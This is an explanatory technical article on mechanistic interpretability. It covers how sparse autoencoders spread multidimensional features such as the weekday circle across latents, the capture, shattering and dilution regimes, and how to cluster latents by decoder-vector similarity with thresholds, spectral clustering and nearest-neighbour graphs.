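# Clustering sparse autoencoder latents to find multidimensional features

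## What are sparse autoencoder latents, and why look for groups of them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each signal, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few pieces, called latents, from a large fixed stock. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something a person can name, such as a city or text in French. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain what a network does from the computations inside it. Some properties that a network represents do not seem to fit into a single latent, and the day of the week is the standard example. To find such properties, researchers group the latents and check whether a group has a structure that none of its members shows alone.

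### Activations, latents and decoder vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, a token has a vector of numbers called its activation. The activation's width, d, is 768 in the small version of GPT-2 and several thousand in larger models.

The individual numbers are hard to interpret because one of them may rise for several unrelated topics. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the rest. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and -1 for opposite. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.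 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that SAEs can return interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and replaces every negative result with zero (the operation called ReLU):

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each entry of z belongs to one latent. A latent is off when its entry is zero; otherwise it fires with a positive strength. The decoder holds a fixed direction in activation space for every latent, its decoder vector v, and adds up these vectors in proportion to the strengths:

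x̂ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_N v_N

Many SAEs also add a constant offset here. The dictionary size, N, is the number of latents in the SAE and is normally several times d. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) mention an SAE with 13 million latents. The active count, L0, is the number of latents that fire on one activation, and it is far smaller than N. Many papers call the latents "features", which confuses a unit of the SAE with a property of the network.

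Training pushes down a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty uses the sum of the strengths instead of L0 because L0 is a count, which changes in jumps and gives the training procedure no slope to follow. Barez and colleagues explain that an SAE could lower this penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking all its strengths and lengthening its decoder vectors to match. Designers prevent this by fixing every decoder vector at length 1. TopK SAEs, a common variant, need no penalty because they keep only the k largest strengths on each activation and set the rest to zero.

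Suppose an activation has three numbers, x = (1.9, 3.6, 1.5), and two latents fire. The first has decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 3. The second has decoder vector (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 2. The decoder adds (1.8, 2.4, 0) and (0, 1.2, 1.6) to get (1.8, 3.6, 1.6), with a squared error of 0.02. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (3 + 2) = 0.05, so the loss is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. L0 is 2 because two latents fire, regardless of the dictionary's size. Since both decoder vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is their dot product, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees.

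### One feature, one direction?

Anyone who interprets an SAE one latent at a time assumes that each feature is a single direction that varies in strength. This is the most familiar form of the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025. Following earlier work, it separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Much evidence supports the weak version. For example, researchers have shifted the sentiment of a model's output by adding one vector to its activations. The strong version is harder to reconcile with how models represent the days of the week.

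The days of the week form a cycle, so placing them on a line from Monday to Sunday puts two neighbours, Sunday and Monday, farthest apart. A circle keeps them adjacent. With the days numbered from Monday = 0, day n sits at the angle 2πn/7 and has coordinates cos(2πn/7) and sin(2πn/7). The first coordinate alone can't distinguish all the days, because it is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, -0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and -0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. A tilted axis would break these ties, but it would still mix days from the two sides of the circle. With both coordinates, each day has its own place next to its neighbours, and "two days later" is the same rotation from any starting day.

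An SAE trained on such activations uses several latents to represent the circle, and their number and arrangement depend on the SAE's size and sparsity. Someone inspecting the latents one by one would find one that fires on Monday, another that fires on Tuesday, and so on. These would look like seven separate items, just as latents for seven dog breeds would, because you can't tell from any single latent that Sunday is next to Monday. Mendel (2024) also emphasizes this ordering in the LessWrong post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. On that reading, the weekday latents are notable because the days come in order, not because their decoder vectors are similar or even share a subspace.

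Real latents also don't correspond neatly to single days. A commenter on Mendel's post re-examined the weekday latents of GPT-2 small and reported that they tend to fire on several days, with different strengths. A researcher who looked at only one of them might label it "early in the week" or give up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that inspecting such directions in isolation can suggest a meaning that is not there.

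### Multidimensional features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) began the systematic search for such groups in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a feature as a function that assigns each input in some set a point in a space of one or more dimensions. The feature is active on that set and contributes nothing elsewhere. It is multidimensional if its space has at least two dimensions. The weekday feature, for example, is active on tokens that name a day and assigns each a point in a plane.

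This definition is too broad, because it would also count two unrelated one-dimensional features taken together as a two-dimensional feature. The feature must also be irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail the first condition, because knowing how far north a place is tells you little about how far east it is. Dog breeds might fail the second, if the network gives each breed its own direction and uses one at a time. The weekday circle meets both conditions. Its two coordinates constrain each other (a point at the far right has to be at middle height), and no choice of axes puts most of the points at zero on one axis so that they vary only along the other.

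Engels and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this definition. It concerns only how the points are distributed, so a shape can satisfy it even if the network never uses that shape. Real data also never meet the conditions exactly, so researchers instead score how reducible a feature is and have some freedom in choosing a cutoff.

With these pieces in place they restate superposition. In the multidimensional superposition hypothesis an activation is a sum

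x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each f is the point that one irreducible feature assigns to the input, and the matrix V places that point in activation space. There are far more features than dimensions, but only a few are active on any token. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular: for a unit vector from one and a unit vector from another, the dot product stays within a small margin δ of zero. If every f is a single number, this is ordinary superposition again.

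The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into d dimensions grows exponentially with d. Engels and colleagues prove that exponentially many planes or other low-dimensional subspaces fit as well, although in the number they can guarantee, the exponent shrinks with the square of the subspace's dimension. If that bound is close to the truth, far fewer features fit when each takes up more dimensions, which would favor representing each feature in as few dimensions as possible.

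Bhalla and colleagues use a closely related version of the hypothesis, in which each term of the sum is a point on a manifold (a low-dimensional shape that can be curved, such as a circle) inside a small flat subspace. A single direction is the simplest case, a ray. They offer this as a model precise enough to prove results about, and do not claim that networks fit it. Engels and colleagues are also cautious, and call their evidence preliminary.

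If the hypothesis holds, latents that represent the same feature lie in a common small subspace, while latents that represent different features point in nearly perpendicular directions. Anyone with an SAE should therefore be able to find these groups among its latents.

### Curved in a plane, or not linear at all

The weekday feature is a circle, but the circle lies in a flat plane, so the feature still adds to other features like any vector, and ordinary linear algebra can isolate its plane. There was a small controversy over whether to call such a feature "non-linear" in 2024, when the paper by Engels and colleagues first appeared as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*.

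Chris Olah of Anthropic replied that the phrase "linear representation" had been used for two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and become more intense by scaling. Olah thought the second claim was much more important. Most interpretability work could adapt with little change if some features had several dimensions, but researchers would have to start over if addition and scaling failed. A circular feature can still be linear in this sense. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, distance along the ray is intensity, and changing the angle changes the meaning.

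Engels and colleagues agreed and added "one-dimensionally" to the title. They explained in a footnote that their features are linear because they lie within a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. The terminology is still inconsistent. Lee and colleagues list the circles as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which is fair if "linear" means "a single direction".

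Some representations do not fit the linear picture at all. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time into a single state vector, to repeat up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks, with state vectors of 48 and 64 numbers, stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, like the layers of an onion. Any direction through the state cuts across several layers. In these networks, swapping linear subspaces to replace the tokens at chosen positions worked 0% of the time, while an edit that used the right scale for the position worked in 83% and 87% of cases. Networks with state vectors of 512 or more numbers did keep a separate subspace for each position.

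Clustering latents looks for small subspaces, so it is suited to structure like that of the weekdays rather than to onion representations, where items share the same directions and differ only in magnitude.

### From latents to candidate features

Most of the searches follow the pattern that Engels and colleagues set, which comes down to four steps:

1. Score pairs of latents for similarity. The score may be the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, or some measure of how often the two fire on the same input.
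2. Cluster the latents, so that those with high scores land in the same group.
3. For each cluster, run the SAE over many activations, set every latent outside the cluster to zero, and keep what the decoder then produces. This is the restricted reconstruction. Inputs on which no latent of the cluster fires drop out.
4. Examine the shape of the resulting cloud of points, either by eye or with numerical tests of irreducibility. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which points vary most, usually supplies the two-dimensional views.

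In the worked example above, a cluster that contained the first latent but not the second would turn the activation into (1.8, 2.4, 0). The third step removes the rest of the activation, such as the topic of the text or the grammar of the sentence. It also includes information about how strongly the latents fire together, which decoder vectors alone do not show. The commenter who rechecked GPT-2's weekday latents could recover the correct order of the days from the decoder vectors alone, but found it much less obvious there than in the reconstructed points.

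Clustering produces candidate features, each a group of latents, with the subspace they span, that might be one multidimensional feature. A candidate still needs to be tested, because a clustering algorithm will divide up any set of latents, even if the network has no multidimensional features. Clustering can also miss real features. Bhalla and colleagues report that similarity between decoder vectors is not necessarily enough to find a manifold.

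Even a clean ring of months in a restricted reconstruction could come from one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to compress 10,000 yes-or-no entries, each recording whether a certain word occurs in a passage, into 1,000 dimensions. Every feature in that data is one-dimensional by construction. The directions for the twelve months still formed a circle, because the names of neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. Principal component analysis of the raw word data also gave the circle, with no network involved.

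Olah suggested looking for continuity. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours one continuous feature over separate features that occur together. A more direct test is to move an activation around the circle and check whether the model's answers about dates change to match.

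## How does an autoencoder spread one curved feature over several latents?

The simplest curved feature is a circle. Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in a plane, varying only the number of latents. The sparsity penalty had weight λ = 0.1, and each SAE had a learned offset b, which the encoder subtracts from every point and the decoder adds back.

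In the SAE with two latents, both fired on every point, and the offset moved the reconstructed circle back to the centre. The SAE with ten latents learned an offset close to zero. Its decoder vectors spread out around the circle, and only some of the ten latents fired on any one point. Rotating the whole set of vectors by a few degrees would work just as well, so no set of ten directions is more natural than another.

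Engels and colleagues then put two circles in perpendicular planes and trained an SAE with 64 latents. Every latent that stayed in use lay almost exactly in one plane or the other. The SAE split each circle into pieces without mixing the two circles. However, the task was easy because each data point came from only one circle.

### Why the penalty favours more latents

These results follow from the rule that a latent's strength can't be negative. Suppose two latents have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Sums of positive multiples of these vectors reach only the upper right quarter of the plane. To reach the whole circle, the SAE needs an offset of (-1, -1), and the point at angle θ then takes strengths of 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ. Each strength is zero at only one point of the circle, so both latents fire almost everywhere. The strengths add up to 2 on average, which gives a penalty of 0.2,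 and any other angle between the two vectors gives a larger penalty.

With four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, the SAE can do without the offset. A point in the upper right quarter uses "right" and "up", with strengths cos θ and sin θ, while "left" and "down" stay off. The average total is now 4/π, or 1.27. In general, if n latents point in evenly spaced directions and each point uses the two nearest, an exact reconstruction takes an average total strength of

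tan(π/n) / (π/n)

The sparsity penalty is 1.03 with ten latents and 1.006 with 24. It can't fall below 1, because decoder vectors of length 1 need strengths that add up to at least 1 to reach a point at distance 1 from the origin. Each extra latent lowers the penalty, but the gains soon become tiny, and adding more latents beyond 24 can lower it by only about 0.006 in total.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed SAEs spreading a circular feature over several latents during training, which they call tiling. Each latent covered one arc of the circle, and the arcs were narrower in SAEs with more latents (they show 4, 8 and 24). The loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle.

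The two-latent solution has another drawback in an SAE trained on a real network. The offset is the same for every activation, so a shift that suits the weekday circle would also apply to tokens that have nothing to do with days, and both latents would have to fire on those tokens to cancel it.

An SAE may not tile a circle finely if the feature varies in intensity, as real features do and the toy circle does not. When Michaud and colleagues added this variation by letting the distance from the centre range from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. For a circle this means four latents, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each of two axes.

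The encoder is probably the cause. Before the ReLU, a latent's value is r cos φ + c (up to a scale factor), where r is the point's distance from the centre (its intensity), φ is its angle from the latent's preferred direction, and c is the latent's learned offset. A latent needs a negative c to fire only on a narrow arc, but the width of that arc changes with intensity. With c = -0.8, the latent fires within 37 degrees of its preferred direction when r is 1, within 66 degrees when r is 2, and not at all when r is 0.5. A given offset therefore produces the intended narrow arc at only one intensity. With c = 0, the latent fires on half the plane at every intensity, and its activation grows in proportion to r.

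Michaud and colleagues consider varying intensity the more realistic case, and they do not claim to know how finely SAEs tile the manifolds in real networks.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. The company's technical paper on the same work gives the definitions.

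In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold and fires together everywhere on it. The latents act as coordinate axes, and their activations give a point's position on the manifold. The SAE with two latents on a circle is an example. The number of latents depends on the dimension of the flat subspace that contains the manifold, so a circle of any size takes two.

In shattering, each latent is active on its own patch of the manifold, and the others are inactive there. Moving along the manifold switches one latent off and the next on. The researchers compare this to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The number of latents grows with the size of the manifold, because a longer curve takes more patches to cover.

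In dilution, many overlapping, partly redundant latents cover the manifold. Several fire at each point, and the set of active latents changes gradually along the manifold. No compact group spans the manifold, and the total number of latents is often around ten times the dimension of the subspace.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well in all three regimes, so a low reconstruction error doesn't tell you which one it is in.

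### A guarantee for capture, and its conditions

The researchers also prove a theorem about when capture has to occur. It uses the dictionary's coherence, μ, which is the largest cosine similarity between any two decoder vectors, ignoring the sign. Suppose that a manifold lies in a k-dimensional flat subspace and that three conditions hold:

1. The dictionary contains k latents whose decoder vectors span exactly that subspace.
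2. The coherence is low enough: μ < 1/(2k - 1).
3. The SAE reconstructs every point of the manifold with an error of at most ε.

Then those k latents alone reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most a constant times ε. Every point on the manifold is an exact combination of those k latents, and the SAE's own combination gives nearly the same point. In a dictionary with low coherence, two very different sparse combinations can't give nearly the same point, so the SAE's activations on all other latents must be close to zero.

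The second condition is strict. For a plane (k = 2), μ must be below 1/3, so every pair of decoder vectors must be between about 71 and 109 degrees apart. For k = 3 the limit is 1/5, and for k = 4 it is 1/7. A single pair anywhere in the dictionary can violate the condition. Ten latents spaced evenly around a circle fail because neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.81, and the four-latent solution fails because "left" and "right" have a similarity of -1. The theorem therefore covers only dictionaries without tiling, and it doesn't show that training will produce such a dictionary.

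The theorem also idealises how the strengths are computed. It takes the decoder vectors from the trained SAE but finds their strengths by orthogonal matching pursuit. Each step picks the decoder vector that best matches what is left of the activation, refits the strengths of all the vectors picked so far, and subtracts their weighted sum from the original activation. A trained SAE's encoder computes the strengths with only one matrix multiplication and one threshold.

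Rebuilding each point on the circle exactly from the two nearest of the ten latents requires each latent's strength to peak sharply at its preferred direction. A ReLU encoder can't do this, because it can produce only a cosine curve with its bottom cut off, which is smooth at the top. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more generally that such a one-step encoder can't recover every sparse code when there are more latents than dimensions. This is a worst-case result, and earlier work had shown that one-step encoders can do well on typical data if their weights start close to the right ones.

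The decoder may be a bigger problem than the encoder, however. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept the SAE's decoder vectors but replaced the trained encoder with a solver that searches for the best sparse code for each input separately. The SAEs still did worse than they should on new combinations of known concepts. When the same solver had the true decoder vectors, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly. They concluded that the SAE's decoder vectors point in substantially wrong directions. Their concepts were one-dimensional, so the result may not carry over to manifolds. If it does, the theorem idealises the encoder, which is the smaller problem, and assumes that the decoder vectors are already right.

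### A benchmark with known manifolds

To find out which regime an SAE settles into, the researchers built a synthetic benchmark of 48 manifolds, all known in advance. It contains six variants of each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. The researchers placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and rescaled it to the same average size, because otherwise the SAE would have used most of its capacity on large shapes such as the Swiss rolls.

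Each sample is the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a small amount of noise. The researchers trained nine TopK SAEs on two million such samples, each with 512 latents and a different number of active latents per sample, from 3 to 25.

Their main measure is the restricted R² score. For one manifold, say a circle, it works as follows:

1. Take all test samples that include the circle, and run the SAE on them.
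2. Choose n latents one at a time, each time taking the latent whose decoder vector explains the most of the circle's remaining variance.
3. Set all other latents to zero and decode.
4. Compare the result with the circle's true contribution to each sample.

The score is 1 minus the squared error divided by the total variance of the true contribution. A score near 1 when n equals the dimension of the manifold's subspace (2 for a circle) means the SAE has captured the manifold. If the score is high only at a much larger n, the SAE has spread the manifold over many latents. To distinguish shattering from dilution, the researchers also counted the latents that fire on a reasonable share of the manifold and measured how much of it each one covers.

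SAEs captured the manifolds best at intermediate active counts. They tiled the manifolds at very low counts and diluted them at high counts. Groups of latents that fire together were cleanest at active counts of roughly 8 to 16. Outside the capture regime, grouping latents after training still recovered some of the manifold structure.

The researchers describe this sweep as "increasing sparsity", by which they mean increasing the active count, the number of latents that fire on each sample. This makes the SAEs less sparse in the ordinary sense.

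Counting dimensions helps explain where the sweet spot falls. A line segment needs 1 dimension, a circle or disk needs 2, a torus needs 4, and the other four shapes need 3 each, so four randomly chosen manifolds need 10 or 11 dimensions in total on average. An SAE with an active count of 3 has fewer than one active latent per manifold. With an active count of 25, it has about six per manifold, more than twice what capture requires.

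By this count, all 48 manifolds together need about 126 of the space's 128 dimensions, so there is hardly any superposition, which should make capture easier than in a real network. The theorem also can't explain the captures that did occur. Applied to the whole sum of four manifolds, its condition would use k of about 10 and require a coherence below about 0.05. But any 512 directions in 128 dimensions must include a pair whose similarity is at least 0.077 in absolute value (the Welch bound), so the condition can't be met. Capture can still occur because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the evidence for the sweet spot comes only from the experiment.

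### Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B

The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs on activations from a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 19, where d is 4,096. The SAEs had dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most had active counts of 64, 128 or 256. The researchers analyzed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

They needed manifolds whose shape they already partly knew, so they collected the model's activations on sentences in which one property varies. Some of these sentences were templates with a blank for a year, a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, or a day and time. The activations for days formed a circle, and those for years formed a helix.

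The variance explained by the best n latents rose with n and levelled off only when n was well above the dimension of each manifold's subspace. Some extra latents are unavoidable because, with positive strengths and no helpful offset, reaching every direction in a k-dimensional subspace takes at least k + 1 latents, or 2k if they come in opposite pairs. But if capturing a manifold needed only these extra latents, the curve would level off soon after k. The published curve averages over manifolds and SAE designs, so it could hide a manifold that one of the designs captures.

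The researchers also plotted how strongly individual latents fire along each manifold. On the "years" manifold, most latents fire over a limited range, with strength that rises and falls smoothly, and these ranges overlap. Many of the SAEs had latents for the decade as well as latents for the last digit of the year, which peak once every ten years. Goodfire reports that on the temperature manifold, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and another for extreme heat fires at the other. On the weekday circle, different latents dominate around different days, although the boundaries between their regions depend on the SAE's design.

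From the late levelling-off and the overlapping response curves, the researchers conclude that real SAEs are in the dilution regime.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence for localised responses, though their results point to a tidier arrangement. They studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text, information it needs in order to predict line breaks. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with ten million latents. Ten of these respond to the character count. Each fires over its own range (one covers roughly 35 to 55 characters, another 45 to 65), the ranges widen as the count grows, and about two latents are active at most counts.

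The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. The ten latents reconstruct this curve closely, with slight kinks near their decoder vectors. Using ten latents for six dimensions, with two active at a time, is much closer to shattering than to heavy dilution. Gurnee and colleagues selected latents with smooth response curves, so they may have left out less regular ones that also encode part of the count. The degree of dilution probably varies between features and dictionaries.

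### What a search should look for

If you want to find a manifold by grouping latents, the regime determines which latents should resemble each other, and in what way.

| Regime | Decoder directions | Latents that fire together | Latents that exclude each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Can be nearly perpendicular | The whole group, all over the manifold | None |
| Shattering | Similar for close neighbours, often opposite for distant ones | At most neighbours, where their patches meet | Nearly all pairs |
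| Dilution | Similar where patches overlap, mixed elsewhere | Latents that share a patch | Latents on separate patches |

Searching for related latents by cosine similarity depends on tiling, where the SAE learns many latents with similar directions in the feature's subspace. Engels and colleagues argue that the SAE should do this because the sparsity penalty discourages using only two latents. If the SAE instead captures the feature with two perpendicular latents that span a plane, the search fails, because their cosine similarity is no higher than that of two latents chosen at random.

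Even under shattering, only neighbouring latents are similar. With seven latents spaced evenly around the weekday circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, days two apart have -0.22, and days three apart have -0.90. The seven are linked only through a chain of neighbours, so a method that requires every pair in a cluster to be similar would split them into separate clusters. The pattern is more complicated on curves that twist through more dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found that the decoder vectors of neighbouring character-count latents are similar, those further apart have negative similarities, and those further apart again have positive ones.

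Fine tiling should also produce many near-duplicate decoder vectors. Michaud and colleagues looked for them in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and found few. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined closely, all those neighbours had stopped firing. This is evidence against very fine tiling but not against coarser tiling, because a circle needs about 26 evenly spaced latents before neighbours have a similarity above 0.97.

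A search by firing pattern has to look for opposite patterns in different regimes. The latents of one manifold fire together under capture but rarely do under shattering, so a search for latents that often fire together would miss the shattered ones. Under dilution, some latents of a manifold fire together and others rarely do. Among the year latents in Llama, for example, one for the 1920s and one for years ending in 3 should both fire on 1923, but the 1920s latent should not fire with one for the 1950s, and the latent for years ending in 3 should not fire with one for years ending in 8.

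It is also hard to establish that two latents exclude each other. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in a thousand will fire together about once in a million tokens by chance, so never seeing them together in a million tokens is weak evidence of exclusion. And a latent for "Monday" will exclude one for "giraffe" just as it excludes one for "Thursday", because no token is both words. A useful score has to compare how often each pair fires together with the rate expected by chance, and allow for the influence of all the other latents. Ising couplings are meant to do both.

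## How are latents grouped by the direction of their decoder vectors?

Decoder vectors stop changing when training ends, so anyone with an SAE can compare their directions without running the language model on any text. Engels and colleagues built their search on these comparisons. They argue that an SAE should represent an irreducible two-dimensional feature with a group of latents that point in similar directions:

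1. If only two latents represented the feature, both would have to fire almost everywhere. Otherwise many points would lie on a line, and the feature wouldn't be irreducible.
2. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so a large SAE should tile the plane with many latents instead.
3. Many directions in one plane are crowded together, so neighbours have a high cosine similarity.
4. Latents for other features lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so their similarity to this group is low.

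Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove two results that support step 2. One is purely geometric. Suppose a feature has p dimensions and size t, covers at least a small patch of directions, and may use at most b latents at a time, where b is less than p. To reconstruct every point with an error of at most ε, the dictionary needs at least

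C (t/ε)^((p − b)/b)

latents for that feature, where C is a constant. In a plane with one latent firing at a time, this minimum doubles whenever the permitted error halves.

The other result is that the penalty on the sum of the strengths can make an extra direction lower the average loss, even if p perpendicular latents already span the subspace and their strengths could be negative. For example, suppose the loss is half the squared error plus the penalty, with λ = 0.1. For the point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1, the lowest possible loss is 0.131 with two latents along the axes, but 0.095 with a single latent at 45 degrees. So the ReLU isn't the only reason extra latents can help. The result doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

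Step 3 is weaker, because "many" latents may still be too few for any two to be similar. Six latents spaced evenly around a circle have a similarity of only 0.5 to their neighbours. In three dimensions, twelve latents at the corners of an icosahedron have no pair with a similarity above 0.45. In the four-latent arrangement that Michaud and colleagues expect for circles of varying intensity, no pair has a similarity above zero. The argument works only if the latents tile the feature fairly finely, and the number of latents required rises quickly with the feature's dimension.

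### A threshold on cosine similarity

The simplest algorithm that Engels and colleagues describe has three steps:

1. Build an affinity graph with an edge between every pair of latents, weighted by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors.
2. Remove every edge whose weight is below a threshold τ.
3. Take the connected components as clusters. Two latents share a component if some path of remaining edges leads from one to the other.

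Suppose an SAE has six latents, three in each of two perpendicular planes. In each plane the decoder vectors point at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Vectors 40 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.77, and the two end vectors, 80 degrees apart, have a cosine of 0.17. All nine pairs with one vector from each plane have a cosine of 0. The clusters depend on the threshold:

| τ | Edges left (of 15) | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
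| 0 | 15 | One cluster of six |
| 0.1 | 6 | The two planes |
| 0.5 | 4 | The two planes |
| 0.8 | 0 | Six single latents |

At τ = 0.5, the two end vectors of each plane no longer share an edge, but both still have an edge to the vector at 40 degrees. So the algorithm puts the end vectors in the same cluster even though they are dissimilar, which is called chaining.

Latents arranged in a circle can form a single cluster only through chains of intermediate latents, because opposite points have a cosine of -1 and no positive threshold τ connects them directly. At τ = 0.5, an edge can span at most 60 degrees, so a path between opposite latents needs at least two others in between. At τ = 0.8, an edge can span at most 37 degrees, so the path needs at least four.

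Seven evenly spaced weekday latents would each be 51 degrees from their neighbours, so at τ = 0.5 they would form a closed ring. The other six would still form one cluster if the SAE failed to learn one of them, but missing two that aren't neighbours would split the remaining five into two clusters.

Chaining can also join latents that don't belong together. Suppose the six-latent SAE learns a seventh latent for a frequent combination of the two features, with a decoder vector halfway between the two vectors at 40 degrees. Its cosine with each of them is 0.71, so at τ = 0.5 it merges both planes into one cluster. The restricted reconstruction of that cluster would mix the two features.

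### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering uses the weights of all the edges together, so a single bridge has less influence. Engels and colleagues used it to divide the roughly 25,000 latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters. The basic version in von Luxburg (2007), *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, works as follows, where m is the number of clusters the user asks for:

1. Build an affinity graph. Its weights w_ij form a matrix W and must not be negative.
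2. Add up the weights of each latent's edges, put these totals on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the graph Laplacian, L = D − W.
3. Find the m eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each has one entry per latent.
4. Give each latent m coordinates, namely its entries in those eigenvectors.
5. Run k-means on these points. This algorithm places m centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle.

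The eigenvectors help because of an identity. For any list of numbers f, one per latent,

fᵀLf = ½ Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

where the sum runs over all i and j. It is small when latents with heavy edges between them have nearly equal numbers. If the graph falls into separate components, then a list with 1 on one component and 0 elsewhere makes the sum exactly zero. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of components.

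For the six latents, let each weight be 1 − φ/90, where φ is the angle in degrees between the lines on which two decoder vectors lie. The weights are 0.56 for vectors 40 degrees apart, 0.11 for vectors 80 degrees apart, and 0 for vectors in different planes. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 0.78, 0.78, 1.67 and 1.67. The two zeros correspond to the two planes. Step 4 maps the three latents of one plane to a single point and the three latents of the other plane to a different point, so k-means easily separates the two groups.

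In a real SAE the planes aren't exactly perpendicular, and weak edges run between the groups. The eigenvectors then approximate the best balanced cut, a division that removes little edge weight without splitting off tiny pieces. Finding this cut exactly is computationally intractable for large graphs. The approximation has no general guarantee, and von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped graphs on which its cut is worse than the best one by a factor that grows with the graph's size. She also recommends a version that scales the Laplacian by each node's total weight, which favours clusters with strong internal connections.

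The seventh latent, which bridges the two planes, is less of a problem here. With the same weights, the eigenvector after the constant one has positive entries for the latents in one plane, negative entries for those in the other, and zero for the seventh. If the user asks for two clusters, k-means keeps the planes apart and has to assign the seventh latent to one of them.

Cosines can be negative, so they can't be used directly as weights. Engels and colleagues used "angular similarity" but don't give a formula for it, and different formulas give different weights. The formula above ignores sign, so opposite vectors have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular vectors 0. A common alternative is 1 − θ/180, where θ is the full angle between the vectors in degrees, which gives 0 for opposite vectors and 0.5 for perpendicular ones.

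The full-angle formula works on the six latents, which cover only part of each plane, but it can fail on complete circles. With 32 latents spaced evenly around each of two circles in perpendicular planes, the eigenvector that separates the planes has an eigenvalue of 32. Four others, which divide the circles into opposite halves, have smaller eigenvalues of about 25.5. If the user asks for two clusters, the algorithm would use one of those four and cut through the circles. Under the formula that ignores sign, the two circles are separate components, so the algorithm finds them immediately.

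Engels and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on their 64-latent SAE for two perpendicular circles in a ten-dimensional space. They set the number of clusters to two, and the clusters matched the two planes exactly. The restricted reconstructions recovered the circles almost perfectly. This result would be hard to reconcile with the full-angle formula if the latents were spread evenly.

The test confirms that the procedure works when its assumptions hold. But the test was easy, because the planes were exactly perpendicular and the researchers supplied the right number of clusters, which nobody knows for a language model.

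### Linking each latent to its nearest neighbours

The Mistral SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained have 65,536 latents each, too many for them to run spectral clustering comfortably. They wrote a simpler algorithm instead:

1. Draw an edge from each latent to the k latents whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own. They used k = 2.
2. Ignore the direction of the edges, so that two latents have an edge if either one is among the other's nearest k.
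3. Remove edges with a cosine similarity below τ. They used τ = 0.5.
4. Take the connected components as clusters.

In the six-latent example, this again gives the two planes. The vector at 40 degrees links to both of its neighbours, and the threshold removes the edge between the end vectors.

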